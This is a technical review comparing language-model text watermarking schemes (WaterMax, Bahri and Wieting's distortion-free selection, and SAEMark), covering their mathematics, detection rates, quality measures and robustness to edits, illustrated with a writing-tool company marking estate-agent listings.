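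Several differences could explain the gap. Fernandez and colleagues chose drafts by counting green tokens with a window of two, which Giboulot and Furon had found too short. A paraphrase also has to follow the original, so its drafts are likely to be more alike than ten attempts at a new story. The results near 100% therefore apply to writing new text, and a supplier whose tool polishes the agents' own drafts should expect lower results.

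Fernandez and colleagues also found that WaterMax can cause false positives in a test that a company could use to check whether a competitor's model has trained on its marked text. The test feeds marked text to the suspect model and counts how often the next word it predicts is green. WaterMax keeps passages whose natural wording happens to be green, so a similar model will predict many green words even if it has never seen marked text. On about 100,000 tokens, the test gave a p-value of one in a million for a model that had not trained on marked text, compared with 0.93 when the test used text from the ordinary green-list method.

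The watermark's main drawback is the extra computing time. On one A100, a data-centre processor, marking all 296 texts took about 30 minutes with WaterMax and six minutes with either token-level scheme. WaterMax generates ten times as much text in only five times as long because the model writes the drafts in parallel. A customer who pays by the token is still charged for all of that text.

### Whether perplexity measures quality

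The claim that WaterMax preserves quality rests largely on perplexity. Giboulot and Furon used OPT-2.7B, an older public model, to measure the perplexity of each watermarked text relative to its unmarked counterpart. They tried most of the usual quality measures, including ratings by a language model, but only perplexity and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text, changed consistently with the strength of the watermark. They therefore considered the other measures unreliable. This consistency shows that perplexity is sensitive to watermarking, but not that text with higher perplexity is worse to read.

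Piet and colleagues rejected perplexity because it favours repetitive text. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that perplexity can reward overconfident but factually wrong text. In Bahri and Wieting's tests, text made by always taking the most likely token had a perplexity of 1.37, while randomly sampled text had 3.50. A language model acting as judge nevertheless preferred the sampled text 49.6% of the time, practically a tie.

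A large rise in perplexity can also go unnoticed. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) tested a token-level mark that adds a strong bonus of 6 to the logits. Median perplexity rose from 4.22 to 9.58. In a separate comparison of product reviews and social media posts, a judge model assessed which text was more believable as a human post. It chose the marked text 49% of the time and the unmarked text 40%, with the rest tied. The judge did not consider accuracy, and the two measurements used different models. Janas and colleagues say they report perplexity only because it is customary.

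How much better WaterMax is than the green list depends largely on how quality is measured. Judging by perplexity, Giboulot and Furon consider the loss of quality tangible at a bonus of 3. Piet and colleagues had a language model rate helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and other qualities, and found that the green list could use a bonus of 5 at low temperatures while lowering the rating by no more than 1%. By that measure, the estate agents' readers might not notice the green list at all, and WaterMax's extra drafts would add little quality by comparison.

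WaterMax's key selects a draft without regard to quality, so without beam search the selected draft should be as good on average as any other. This is a better argument for WaterMax than its perplexity scores, though perplexity is still a useful check on the beam search, which could introduce unlikely words. But measuring one reply per prompt can't show the loss of variety that comes from using the same key for every reply.

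Tasks with checkable answers would provide stronger evidence about text quality. Piet and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed 17.5% of the tests on programming problems without a watermark, 11% with the green list and 11.5% with Aaronson's rule, even though neither watermark had lowered the ratings of its essays and stories. Giboulot and Furon tested WaterMax only on open-ended writing, where a wrong word rarely makes the whole text fail.

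## Bahri and Wieting: selection that keeps the model's probabilities, 2024 to 2026

Giboulot and Furon relied mainly on measurements to show that WaterMax preserves text quality. Bahri and Wieting, of Google DeepMind, wanted a proof that selection doesn't change the probability of any text. Simply keeping the highest-scoring candidate rules out such a proof, because it is biased against continuations that are sampled more than once. In 2024 Bahri and Wieting released a scheme that corrects this bias, and in 2026 they published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

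### One round of selection

The software builds a text in rounds:

1. Ask the model for $m$ continuations of at most $k$ tokens each.
2. Merge identical continuations and record how often each one came up. Call this count $c$.
3. Hash every run of four tokens with the key to get a number between 0 and 1. A run may reach back into text from earlier rounds but not into the prompt, which the detector won't have.
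4. If a run occurs more than once among the candidates, keep its number in one place, picked at random, and drop it everywhere else. Give a candidate that has no numbers left a new random one.
5. Add up each candidate's numbers and convert the sum into a value $u$, the probability that the same quantity of random numbers would give a smaller sum.
6. Keep the candidate with the largest $u^{m/c}$, append it to the text and start the next round.

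The conversion in step 5 makes candidates of different lengths comparable. For example, three numbers that sum to 2.1 and two that sum to 1.5 both give a $u$ of about 0.88.

Suppose the company asks for four continuations of a listing and gets one of them twice. (The values of $u$ are invented.)

| Continuation | Count $c$ | $u$ | $u^{4/c}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is off-street parking for two cars. | 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
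| A paved drive gives parking for two cars. | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| The drive has room for two cars. | 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The second sentence has the highest $u$, but the company publishes the first because its exponent is 2 instead of 4, and a smaller exponent reduces a number below 1 by less.

The detector doesn't require $m$, $k$ or the positions where each round began. It hashes each distinct run of tokens in the text to a number, adds up the numbers and converts the sum to $u$, and the p-value is $1-u$. For 200 unmarked tokens, the sum is about 100, with a standard deviation of 4.1, so a text of that length with a sum of 110 has a p-value of 0.007. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) supports counting each run only once by showing that, for Aaronson's rule, one value from each set of repeats is enough.

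The method works with a model service that returns plain text, because the company can split the text into tokens itself. If the service has no length limit, $k$ can be the length of the longest reply in the batch, but longer continuations leave fewer choices per text, which weakens the watermark.

### Why the exponent works

The rule is Aaronson's, with the observed share $c/m$ in place of the model's probability. If every $u$ is uniform, the integral for a token's chance of winning carries over, and candidate $i$ wins with probability

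$$\frac{c_i}{m}\int_0^1 x^{\left(\sum_j c_j\right)/m-1}\,dx = \frac{c_i}{m},$$

because the counts add up to $m$. In the example, the first sentence wins for half of all keys and each of the others for a quarter. Without the exponent, each would win for a third.

Averaged over many keys, the scheme is therefore equivalent to picking one of the $m$ draws at random. If the model writes a continuation with probability $p$, it appears $mp$ times on average among the draws, and the company publishes it with probability $mp/m = p$. The same holds in each later round, given the text so far, so multiplying the probabilities of all rounds gives the whole text its original probability.

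The correction weakens the mark only a little. A winner with count $c$ has an average $u$ of $m/(m+c)$, which is 0.67 for the duplicated sentence and 0.80 for the other two. The overall average is 0.73, compared with 0.75 for taking the best of three distinct sentences.

The same problem arises with images when several candidates share a score. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* first describes a remedy in which one candidate from each group with the same score competes, and a second random step compensates for the group's size. The final algorithm uses Gumbel selection instead, and Bahri and Wieting's proof also uses a Gumbel argument.

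### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires every $u$ to be an independent uniform number. Step 4 removes the most obvious violation, in which several candidates share a phrase and therefore part of their score. It does not cover phrases that return in a later round, because the published code compares runs only within a round. If "with views over the" has a high number under the key, it raises the score of every candidate that contains it throughout the listing.

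The scheme could avoid this by storing the runs it has already scored and skipping them when they recur, much as SynthID-Text skips repeated contexts. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that such skipping changes little when the context is at least three tokens long, because contexts of that length rarely repeat.

Using one key for many texts is a bigger problem. Bahri and Wieting illustrate it with a model that has only two possible continuations, equally likely. If $m$ is very large, both come up about equally often, and the key selects the same one every time. Two unmarked replies would agree half the time. Two replies marked with the exponent rule and a single key agree about 73% of the time for $m = 4$, 90% for $m = 32$ and 98% for $m = 1{,}024$. The proof still holds, since another key might have selected the other continuation.

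No scheme can avoid this loss of variety entirely. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish between preserving the probabilities of one text and preserving those of many texts together. They prove that a watermark that does the second has zero strength if its keys ever repeat, because texts that a detector can recognise as marked with a certain key must differ as a group from ordinary ones.

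Bahri and Wieting suggest drawing each key at random from a set, which would restore some variety. But the detector then has to try every key, and Wu and colleagues point out that this raises the false positive rate, just as giving each customer a separate key does.

Bahri and Wieting also tested the independence assumption. They marked replies to 20 prompts, pooled the values of $u$ for all candidates, and compared their distribution with a uniform one.

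| Tokens per run | $k$ | Largest gap from uniform | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.2 points | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 | 5.0 points | practically zero |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 points | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.0 points | 0.067 |

Independence clearly fails for short runs. With four tokens and $k = 1$ it still fails, but the gap is small. The result for $k = 10$ is more reassuring, although that test was less sensitive because it used fewer than half as many values. Bahri and Wieting did not test $k = 50$, the most practical of their settings for an outsider. The test can also miss dependence, because the pooled values can be evenly spread even if the candidates within each round tend to score high or low together.

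### The dispute with WaterMax

WaterMax has no exponent, so every distinct draft has the same chance of winning, however often it came up. Giboulot and Furon worked out the consequences in an appendix. With two drafts, the scheme is exactly distortion-free, because the drafts are either identical or win half the time each. With more, it publishes the model's likelier drafts too rarely. If a chunk has probability $p$ and all the other drafts differ from one another, WaterMax publishes it with probability

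$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{n+1}-p^{n+1}}{(n+1)(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the model ends 20% of its listings with "Viewing is highly recommended". With ten drafts, WaterMax would use this ending in about 10% of listings. An ending with a probability of 1% would drop only to 0.96%.

Giboulot and Furon call their scheme, WaterMax, almost distortion-free because any particular long chunk of tokens is very unlikely. That is reasonable for news stories and fiction, but less so for writing with stock sentences. *TextSeal* lists WaterMax as distortion-free without qualification, which contradicts Giboulot and Furon's own appendix. Bahri and Wieting are right on the formal point, and since the exponent only requires counting duplicates, there is little reason to omit it. Beam search would also break their guarantee.

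Their other objection is that WaterMax's theory ignores entropy, yet WaterMax detected nearly all marked texts at every temperature that Giboulot and Furon tried. Both can be true because selection needs only enough entropy to make the drafts differ. Beyond that point, the number of drafts limits the evidence from each choice, so more entropy adds nothing. Even if a chunk has only 256 equally likely continuations, ten drafts are all different 84% of the time, and beam search rules out duplicates.

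When Bahri and Wieting set $k = 1$, each candidate is a single token. After "2 + 2 =", a thousand draws may contain only one distinct candidate, so entropy matters at every step. For this setting, they prove a lower bound on the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} \geq \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{3T\lambda^2\alpha^2}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\ln m}\left(\frac{m}{m+1}-\frac12\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of distinct runs in the text and $\alpha$ is the average entropy, in nats, of the tokens drawn in each round. If all the draws were different and $m$ were very large, 50 tokens would guarantee an AUC of 97%. But real replies in their tests mostly averaged between 0.5 and 3 nats of entropy per token. At 1 nat and $m = 1{,}024$, 100 tokens guarantee an AUC of only 61%. The bound rises with entropy, but it is far too low to predict actual detection rates.

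In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) measured the effect in the same setting. They sorted prompts by the entropy of the model's replies, and detection accuracy was about ten percentage points lower for the lowest-entropy fifth than for the highest-entropy fifth.

### Detection with and without logits

In the main experiments of the 2024 paper, the public model Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 5,233 prompts that asked for brainstorming, writing, general knowledge or summaries. Bahri and Wieting prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens. They then cut the replies to seven lengths between 25 and 250 tokens and pooled all lengths to compute the AUC. For the unmarked texts, the same model always took its most likely token.

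They also report the AUC for false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where chance is about 50. The third column gives the average detection rate over that range, calculated from this AUC assuming the standard rescaling. The paraphrasing column covers only texts of 150 tokens or more, which Gemini 1.5 Pro reworded.

| Scheme | AUC | Average detection up to 1% false positives | AUC with 10% of tokens replaced | AUC after paraphrasing |
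|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 97.9% | 67% | 94.8% | 58.8% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 97.0% | 67% | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| Selection, $k=1$, $m=1{,}024$ | 97.7% | 80% | 94.0% | 52.8% |
| Selection, $k=10$, $m=32$ | 98.2% | 78% | 94.0% | 55.0% |
| Selection, $k=50$, $m=16$ | 92.7% | 34% | 83.1% | 50.5% |
| Selection, $k=50$, $m=32$ | 94.2% | 43% | 85.5% | 51.1% |

Bahri and Wieting conclude that their scheme can compete with token-level watermarks and sometimes beat them. Most of the evidence comes from $k = 1$. Someone with the logits can run this setting with little computation by drawing 1,024 tokens from the model's table of probabilities. The writing-tool company doesn't have the logits, so it would have to send 1,024 requests for every token, or about 205,000 for a 200-token listing. With $k = 50$ and $m = 32$, the same listing takes 128 requests and 6,400 generated tokens.

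At $k = 50$, the green list does better than selection on this model. With a bonus of 2, it has nearly the same perplexity as selection with 32 candidates (3.69 and 3.67), and a judge model rated the two about equally, but the green list's average detection rate is 67%, compared with 43% for selection. Selection's lead over Aaronson's rule at $k = 1$ also depends on the choice of unmarked texts for comparison. When these were ordinary random samples, Aaronson's rule had an average detection rate of about 86%, compared with 81% for selection.

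When Gemma-7B-Instruct answered 4,885 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", selection at the practical setting of $k = 50$ and $m = 16$ had an AUC of 89.7%. A green list with about the same perplexity had an AUC of only 61.6%, but it used a very weak bonus of 0.5. With a bonus of 2, the green list's AUC was 87.8%, and it detected slightly more texts than selection at low false positive rates, but its perplexity rose from 1.65 to 1.84. Selection at $k = 50$ is therefore a good option for Gemma if the company will accept only a very small change in perplexity.

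More candidates help most when the continuations are long. At $k = 50$ on Mistral, the AUC rose from 69.6% with two candidates to 82.9% with four and 92.7% with 16. Doubling to 32 candidates added another 1.5 points. At $k = 1$, the AUC stopped improving at about 16 candidates because further draws mostly repeated the same tokens.

The perplexities are harder to reconcile with a distortion-free watermark. On Mistral, ordinary sampling gave 3.50, while selection gave 2.61 with $k = 1$ and $m = 1{,}024$, and 4.10 with $k = 10$ and $m = 2$. Bahri and Wieting count the 2.61 as an advantage over Aaronson's rule, which gave 2.81, but they also say the aim is to leave perplexity unchanged. Key reuse may explain some of the drop. According to *TextSeal*, Aaronson's rule can loop when a repeated context keeps producing the same token, and repetitive text has low perplexity. On Gemma, selection gave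 between 1.61 and 1.67, close to the 1.63 of ordinary sampling.

The tests also showed the loss of variety. When the judge chose the best of three replies and compared it with the reply made by always taking the model's most likely token, it preferred the chosen reply 66.4% of the time with $k = 1$ and $m = 2$, and 62.2% with $m = 1{,}024$. Aaronson's rule produced the same reply all three times, so its figure was 45.3% whether the judge saw one reply or three.

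Paraphrasing removes almost all of the watermark's signal. Bahri and Wieting suggest scoring units of meaning instead of runs of tokens, but point out that the candidates would then share many units, because most of them say much the same thing. Another of their ideas, buying one reply and having a cheaper model paraphrase it $m$ times, has the same problem.

Adding a trained classifier, which needs no key, can make up for some of the watermark's weakness on short texts. In Bahri and Wieting's 2025 tests on Gemma, the $k = 1$ watermark alone distinguished marked replies of 100 tokens from human ones with 89.9% accuracy, and adding the classifier raised this to 98.6%. But the classifier recognises Gemma's style, so it can't tell the company's listings from those of another firm that uses Gemma.

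### Predicted and measured detection

Bahri and Wieting can calculate the detection rate exactly for one score. They replace the uniform number for each run with the negative of a gamma variable of shape $1/k$, so that the $k$ numbers in a candidate add up to the negative of an exponential variable. If no candidate or run repeats, the negative of a text's total follows a gamma distribution of shape $T/k$, with a mean $m$ times smaller in marked text than in unmarked text. WaterMax's optimal detector has the same formula, with $T/k$ chunks and $m$ drafts, but Bahri and Wieting's detector needs only the total for the whole text, not the positions where the chunks begin.

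For a 100-token text with $k = 50$ and $m = 64$, the formula predicts 99.9% detection at 1% false positives, even though the text involves only two choices. With 32 candidates instead of 64, it predicts 95%, but the measured average for uniform scores was 43%.

Part of this gap arises because the pool mixes texts of different lengths. A text of 25 tokens contains only half of one choice, and even ideal drafts would average roughly 60% across this mix. Shared phrases and duplicates probably account for much of the rest. Bahri and Wieting tested the gamma score at $k = 10$, where in theory more candidates always help. Its AUC fell from 89.4% with four candidates to 82.1% with 32, because more candidates meant more repetition. The ordinary detector with uniform scores reached 98.2% with 32 candidates.

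The gamma score is also fragile. Most of its numbers are close to zero, and marked text differs from unmarked text in lacking a few large ones, so a single edit can spoil the total by introducing a large number. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random would cut the predicted detection rate from 99.9% to about 25%. Bahri and Wieting recommend uniform scores partly because they spread the mark over more tokens.

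Bahri and Wieting found that a likelihood-ratio test can improve detection on unedited text. For $k = 50$ and $m = 32$, they simulated how uniform scores are distributed in marked text and tested for that distribution, which raised the AUC from 94.2% to 95.5%. With 10% of tokens replaced, the test lowered the AUC from 85.5% to 84.0%, so the simple sum is the better choice for a company that expects its listings to be edited.

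### Several keys in one text

Marked continuations have the same probabilities as ordinary ones, so a second firm can treat them as ordinary draws and select again with its own key. Each firm in a chain of resellers can add its own mark this way. If three firms each choose among four candidates, the model has to generate 64 continuations for every one that reaches the customer.

The firms can also test a text together without revealing their keys. Each computes a p-value, and Fisher's method combines them by adding $-2\ln p$ for each firm. For two firms with p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, the sum is 13.5, which gives a joint p-value of 0.009.

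The proof for chains assumes that repeated calls to the upstream firm give independent replies. If that firm always uses the same key, its replies are more alike than ordinary ones, so the next firm has fewer distinct candidates to choose from and its watermark is weaker.

A single company gains nothing from splitting its candidates among several keys. Bahri and Wieting compared one key that chooses among 32 candidates with five nested keys that each choose between two, which also takes 32 draws. The AUC fell from 97.8% with one key to 96.3% with five at $k = 1$, and from 94.2% to 83.3% at $k = 50$.

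The formula for the evidence from one choice explains the difference. A single choice among 32 distinct candidates supplies 2.5 nats, while five choices between two supply 0.19 nats each, or 0.97 in total. Fisher's method may also lose some of that evidence. *TextSeal*, which alternates between two keys to make replies more varied, detects its watermark better by adding the two keys' scores for each token than by combining their p-values. Separate firms could add scores this way only if they shared them for every token.

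## SAEMark: choosing sentences by their features to identify a user, 2025

WaterMax and the scheme by Bahri and Wieting both score text by hashing short runs of tokens, so changing one word replaces several scores with unrelated numbers. *SAEMark* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a property of each sentence. Anyone with the right software can take the measurement, and the key determines only the writing tool's target values. If the company gives each estate agent a separate key, each agent's listings will follow a different series of values, so the company can identify whose account produced a text.

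A measured property should change only slightly when the wording does. The drawback is that candidates with similar wording also get similar scores. A measurement may give "a walled garden" and "a garden with a wall" nearly the same score, whereas a hash gives them unrelated numbers, which lets the company choose between them.

### Measuring a sentence with a helper model

The measurement uses a second language model, which processes the candidates but doesn't generate text. Yu and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small public model from Google. Its 20th layer represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. A single number in this list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores most concepts as combinations of many numbers.

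A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates these combinations. It converts the list into a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries called features, of which fewer than 5% are active for any token. Many features match something a person can name, such as Python function definitions or the colour blue. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{Dec}(f)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

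where $h$ is the original list, $f$ is the list of features and $\mathrm{Dec}(f)$ is the network's reconstruction of $h$ from them. The first term penalises lost information. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, so it pushes most of them to zero.

Other researchers had already released such autoencoders for Gemma to study how the model works, so Yu and colleagues didn't have to train one. The helper needs only the text, so the text can come from any commercial service. In the main experiments it came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba.

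The software then reduces each sentence to a single number, the Feature Concentration Score. It finds the strongest feature for each token, ignoring very common features such as those for punctuation, and collects these features in a set $S$ without duplicates. The score is the share of the sentence's total feature strength that belongs to $S$:

$$\mathrm{FCS} = \frac{\sum_t \sum_{i \in S} f_{t,i}}{\sum_t \lVert f_t \rVert_1}.$$

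In an earlier preprint, Yu and colleagues give the example "Would you be able to travel through time". Two of its eight tokens have the same strongest feature, so $S$ contains seven features. Their combined strength is 7.87 out of a total of 61.9, which gives a score of 0.127.

Yu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of focused text and point out that good writing can score high or low. The score probably also depends on length, because each extra token can add a feature to $S$ but cannot remove one. Across 1,000 machine-written sentences, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.142 and a standard deviation of 0.029. When Yu and colleagues included the common features, which the score normally ignores, the AUC fell from almost 100% to 85%.

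### Aiming for ten targets

To mark a text, the software works as follows:

1. Use the key to seed a random number generator, which produces a target score for each sentence.
2. Ask the model for $N$ candidates for the next sentence, or the next function if the text is code.
3. Measure each candidate with the helper model.
4. Keep the candidate whose score is closest to the target, append it and move on to the next target.
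5. At the end, check that the scores and targets cover nearly the same range. If they don't, start the text again.

In one of the preprint's examples, the target is 0.172 and three candidates score 0.156, 0.052 and 0.268, so the software keeps the first, which is closest. The standard settings are ten sentences per text, 50 candidates per sentence and at most 15 attempts. One attempt therefore generates 500 candidate sentences and 15 attempts generate 7,500, which raises the cost for a customer who pays by the token.

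The published version replaces each score with the share of natural sentences that score lower, which spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. Apart from effects at the ends of the scale, keeping the candidate closest to the target out of $N$ then gives as much evidence as keeping the highest of $N$ hash scores. For 50 candidates that is 2.93 nats per sentence, or 29 nats for ten sentences. Identifying one of 1,024 customers requires $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.9$ nats, so in the ideal case ten sentences are more than enough.

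The candidates are all ordinary model outputs, but the selection isn't distortion-free. The software sets its target scores without regard to what the model is likely to write next, as SemStamp does with its regions. If most natural continuations score low and the target is high, the software will keep an unusual one. The targets also depend only on the key and the sentence's position, so every text from one customer opens with a sentence chosen for the same score.

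### How often a candidate comes close enough

Yu and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one candidate lands within 10% of its target. They take the hardest target to be two standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.200, so a candidate must score between 0.180 and 0.220. For one candidate, the probability is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.220-0.142}{0.029}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.180-0.142}{0.029}\right) = \Phi(2.69)-\Phi(1.31) \approx 0.091.$$

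All $N$ candidates miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of success is about 61% with 10 candidates, 85% with 20 and 99% with 50.

This isn't actually the hardest target. The tolerance is a tenth of the target, so the accepted range is narrower for low targets.

| Target | Accepted scores | One candidate | $N=10$ | $N=20$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (two deviations above the mean) | 0.180 to 0.220 | 9% | 61% | 85% | 99% |
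| 0.142 (the mean) | 0.128 to 0.156 | 38% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.084 (two deviations below the mean) | 0.076 to 0.092 | 3.3% | 28% | 48% | 81% |

The calculation also assumes that the candidates for one position vary as much as the 1,000 sentences used to measure the distribution. These candidates all continue the same text, so they are likely to be more alike, particularly in code, and the real chances are probably lower.

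The chance that every sentence in a text lands within 10% of its target is lower than these figures for one sentence, although Yu and colleagues suggest that success over a whole text is higher. With ten candidates and ten targets of 0.200, that chance is under 1%. The scheme succeeds more often than this because most targets lie closer to the mean and the detector tolerates some misses.

The targets have to be scores that natural sentences can reach. In the preprint, targets with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gave an AUC of almost 100%. Raising these to 0.20 and 0.04 lowered the AUC to 84%. At 0.30 and 0.06, the AUC was 51%, about the same as guessing, because natural sentences almost never score that high.

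### What the detector tests

The detector splits a text into sentences, scores each one with the helper model and compares the scores with each key's targets in turn. Before any statistical test, the scores must pass two alignment filters. The gap between the highest and lowest scores must be 95% to 105% of the same gap for the targets, and at least 95% of the targets must lie between the lowest and highest scores.

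With ten sentences, the second filter requires all ten targets to lie in that range, because nine would be only 90%. The scores must therefore span the whole range of the targets and at most 5% more. This excludes most unrelated texts, but editing one sentence can make a marked text fail if that sentence had the highest or lowest score.

The published version then applies "Student's t-test" to the scores and targets. The best-known test of that name compares two averages, and a high value would mean that the scores differ from the targets, which is the opposite of a match. The preprint explains that the test concerns the slope $\beta$ in

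$$\gamma_j = \beta\tau_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the score of sentence $j$, $\tau_j$ is its target and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The null hypothesis is that $\beta$ is zero or negative. The detector is thus meant to check whether the scores rise and fall with the targets.

The printed equation doesn't do this, because it has no intercept, which forces the line through zero. All scores and targets are positive, so the slope is positive for every text and every key. Ten unrelated scores with the usual mean and spread would give a $t$ of about 11, far above the 2.3 needed to pass. As printed, the test would accept practically everything, and only the filters would reject unmarked text.

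With an intercept, the test becomes an ordinary test of correlation, which is presumably what Yu and colleagues intended. At the 5% level they suggest, a text of ten sentences would then need a correlation of at least 0.63 between scores and targets to pass. Without the filters, an unrelated text would reach that for 2.5% of keys.

### Detection and quality

Yu and colleagues set each detector to a false positive rate of 1% and tested it with a single key. They report F1 scores, and the table also gives the detection rate, which is easier to interpret.

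| Texts | SAEMark F1 | SAEMark detected | Green list F1 | Green list detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Chinese summaries | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Python code | 66.3% | 50.2% | 48.0% | 31.9% |
| Replies to instructions | 84.6% | 73.9% | 88.8% | 80.4% |

SAEMark and the green-list scheme are practically equal on English and Chinese text. SAEMark does better on code, where it also beats SWEET, a token-level scheme designed for code, by 66.3% to 62.4%, but it still misses half of the marked programs. The green-list scheme is ahead on replies to instructions, the category closest to what a writing tool does. That test set had only 169 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

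SAEMark may not need 50 candidates. On English text, it detected 77.4% of marked texts with 5 candidates, 96.8% with 10, 98.7% with 20 and 99.8% with 50.

To test quality, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare marked replies with unmarked ones. It judged 67.6% of SAEMark's replies to be no worse, against 41.5% for the green list and 36.0% for SynthID-Text. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison between two sets of unmarked replies. If GPT-4o declared a tie 35% of the time, a set of replies exactly as good as the unmarked ones would also score about 67.5%. The low figure for SynthID-Text is surprising, since Google found no significant loss of quality in its tests with users and raters.

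In a second test, which included an unwatermarked baseline, a judge model rated replies from three public models on a scale of 1 to 5. Waterfall (Lau et al., 2024) is a multi-bit scheme that has a language model paraphrase the text.

| Scheme | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 4.13 | 3.69 | 4.26 |
| SAEMark | 4.05 | 3.85 | 4.23 |
| Waterfall | 4.02 | 3.62 | 4.19 |
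| Green list | 3.97 | 3.56 | 3.98 |

SAEMark scored slightly below the unmarked text on two models and 0.16 above it on the third. Nothing in the method should improve a reply, so the gain roughly indicates how noisy the ratings are. Both losses are smaller than the gain, which supports the claim that selection does little harm to quality.

### The claim about speed

Relative to a latency of 1.00 for SAEMark, Yu and colleagues report 3.24 for the green list, 3.29 for another token-level scheme and 1.06 for Waterfall. SAEMark generates 50 candidates for each sentence, but it was faster than adding a bonus to some logits because it ran on highly optimised serving software, which generates candidates in parallel and reuses the computation for their shared beginning. That software had no efficient versions of the token-level schemes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as a practical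 advantage.

This was an advantage for someone choosing among the tools available in 2025, but the figures are weak evidence about the methods themselves. Dathathri and colleagues found that an efficient implementation of the green list added 0.28% to the time per token. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) found SAEMark about 12 times slower on equivalent hardware than their own scheme, which marks text by altering the model's internal activations. Their scheme takes roughly 1.65 times as long as unmarked generation, so SAEMark takes about 20 times as long.

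### Changing a few words

Yu and colleagues' main robustness tests changed individual words. The table gives the AUC after each kind of edit.

| Words changed | Deleted | Replaced by synonyms | Replaced by synonyms that fit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 97.6% |
| 15% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 95.3% |

The measurement still works when substitutes fit the context, with an AUC of 82.3% even after half of the words were replaced. Careless edits lower the AUC more quickly. The deletions in the table also preserved the structure of the text, but deleting 10% of the words without preserving it lowered the AUC to 82.5%.

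Harel-Canada and Sahai got much worse results. They generated 100 texts with Gemma-2 2B and allowed about 2.3% false positives. SAEMark detected 99% of the unedited texts, but only 27% after context-aware synonym replacement, 11% after ordinary synonym replacement and 2% after word deletion. The green list detected at least 99% after each of these edits. After a full paraphrase, SAEMark detected 4%. Later selection schemes withstand paraphrasing much better.

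Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 85.8% corresponds to detecting only about 31% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 2.3%. The rest may be due to stronger edits or differences in how the two groups ran the detector. Harel-Canada and Sahai were also testing a competitor to their own scheme.

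SAEMark detected 6% of texts in a further test that shuffled their sentences. This is expected from the design, because the third target belongs to the third sentence. Moving, adding or removing a sentence near the beginning therefore pairs most of the later scores with the wrong targets. An estate agent who adds an opening line to a listing could accidentally remove the mark.

On the larger Gemma-2 9B, SAEMark detected only 13% of texts even before any edits. Harel-Canada and Sahai conclude that features tuned to the 2B model don't transfer to the 9B one. But Yu and colleagues had achieved nearly perfect detection on text from Qwen, an unrelated model, using a 2B helper. The 9B texts marked with SAEMark were also unusually predictable, with a perplexity 41% below that of unmarked text. If the model's output was repetitive, the software would have had few distinct candidates to choose from,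 which could explain the failure equally well. The company should test SAEMark on its own model before relying on the published detection rates.

### Searching a thousand keys

Each SAEMark message is the number of a key. To read a ten-bit message, the detector tries all 1,024 keys and returns the number of the one that fits best. The helper model has to measure the text only once, so the search takes little computation.

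Yu and colleagues report an accuracy above 90% for ten-bit messages, enough for 1,024 users, and 75% for 13 bits, or 8,192 users. Both figures are for texts of fixed length, which was ten sentences in the preprint's tests. The preprint's accuracy figures for 8,192 users are inconsistent. It gives 75% for English and 65% for Chinese in one place, but its test of the filters gives 88% with them and 64% without.

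High accuracy at telling users apart doesn't show how often the detector would attribute a text to a user when no user generated it. The 1% false positive rate in the main results applies to one key. At that rate, a search through 1,024 keys would match an unmarked listing to about ten customers by accident. If the keys behave independently, the chance of no match is $0.99^{1024}$, or about one in 30,000. The detector reports only the best match, so the company would see one customer confidently identified and not the nine or so others who also matched.

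To bring the chance of any false accusation back to 1%, the false-positive rate for each key must be about one in 100,000. For a correlation test on ten sentences, this raises the required correlation from 0.72 to 0.95. A text with 20 sentences needs a correlation of only 0.80. Choosing from fifty widely varying candidates should often bring the correlation for an unedited text above 0.95, but a few edits could easily bring it back below.

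The published tests can't show whether SAEMark achieves a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000. In a sample of 500 unmarked texts, a rate of 1% means five false positives, but a rate of one in 100,000 would almost certainly produce none.

The preprint suggests a stricter rule that requires eight of ten sentences to match. It gives 99% accuracy for 1,024 users with "minimal false attributions", but does not define a match. Suppose a match is a score within 10% of the target, and the targets are spread evenly over two standard deviations either side of the mean. An unrelated sentence then matches about 23% of the time, and at least eight of ten unrelated sentences match a given key about once in 4,200 tries. With 1,024 keys, more than one in five unmarked texts would match at least one user. The alignment filters would lower that figure, but probably not enough to make the rule safe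 on its own.

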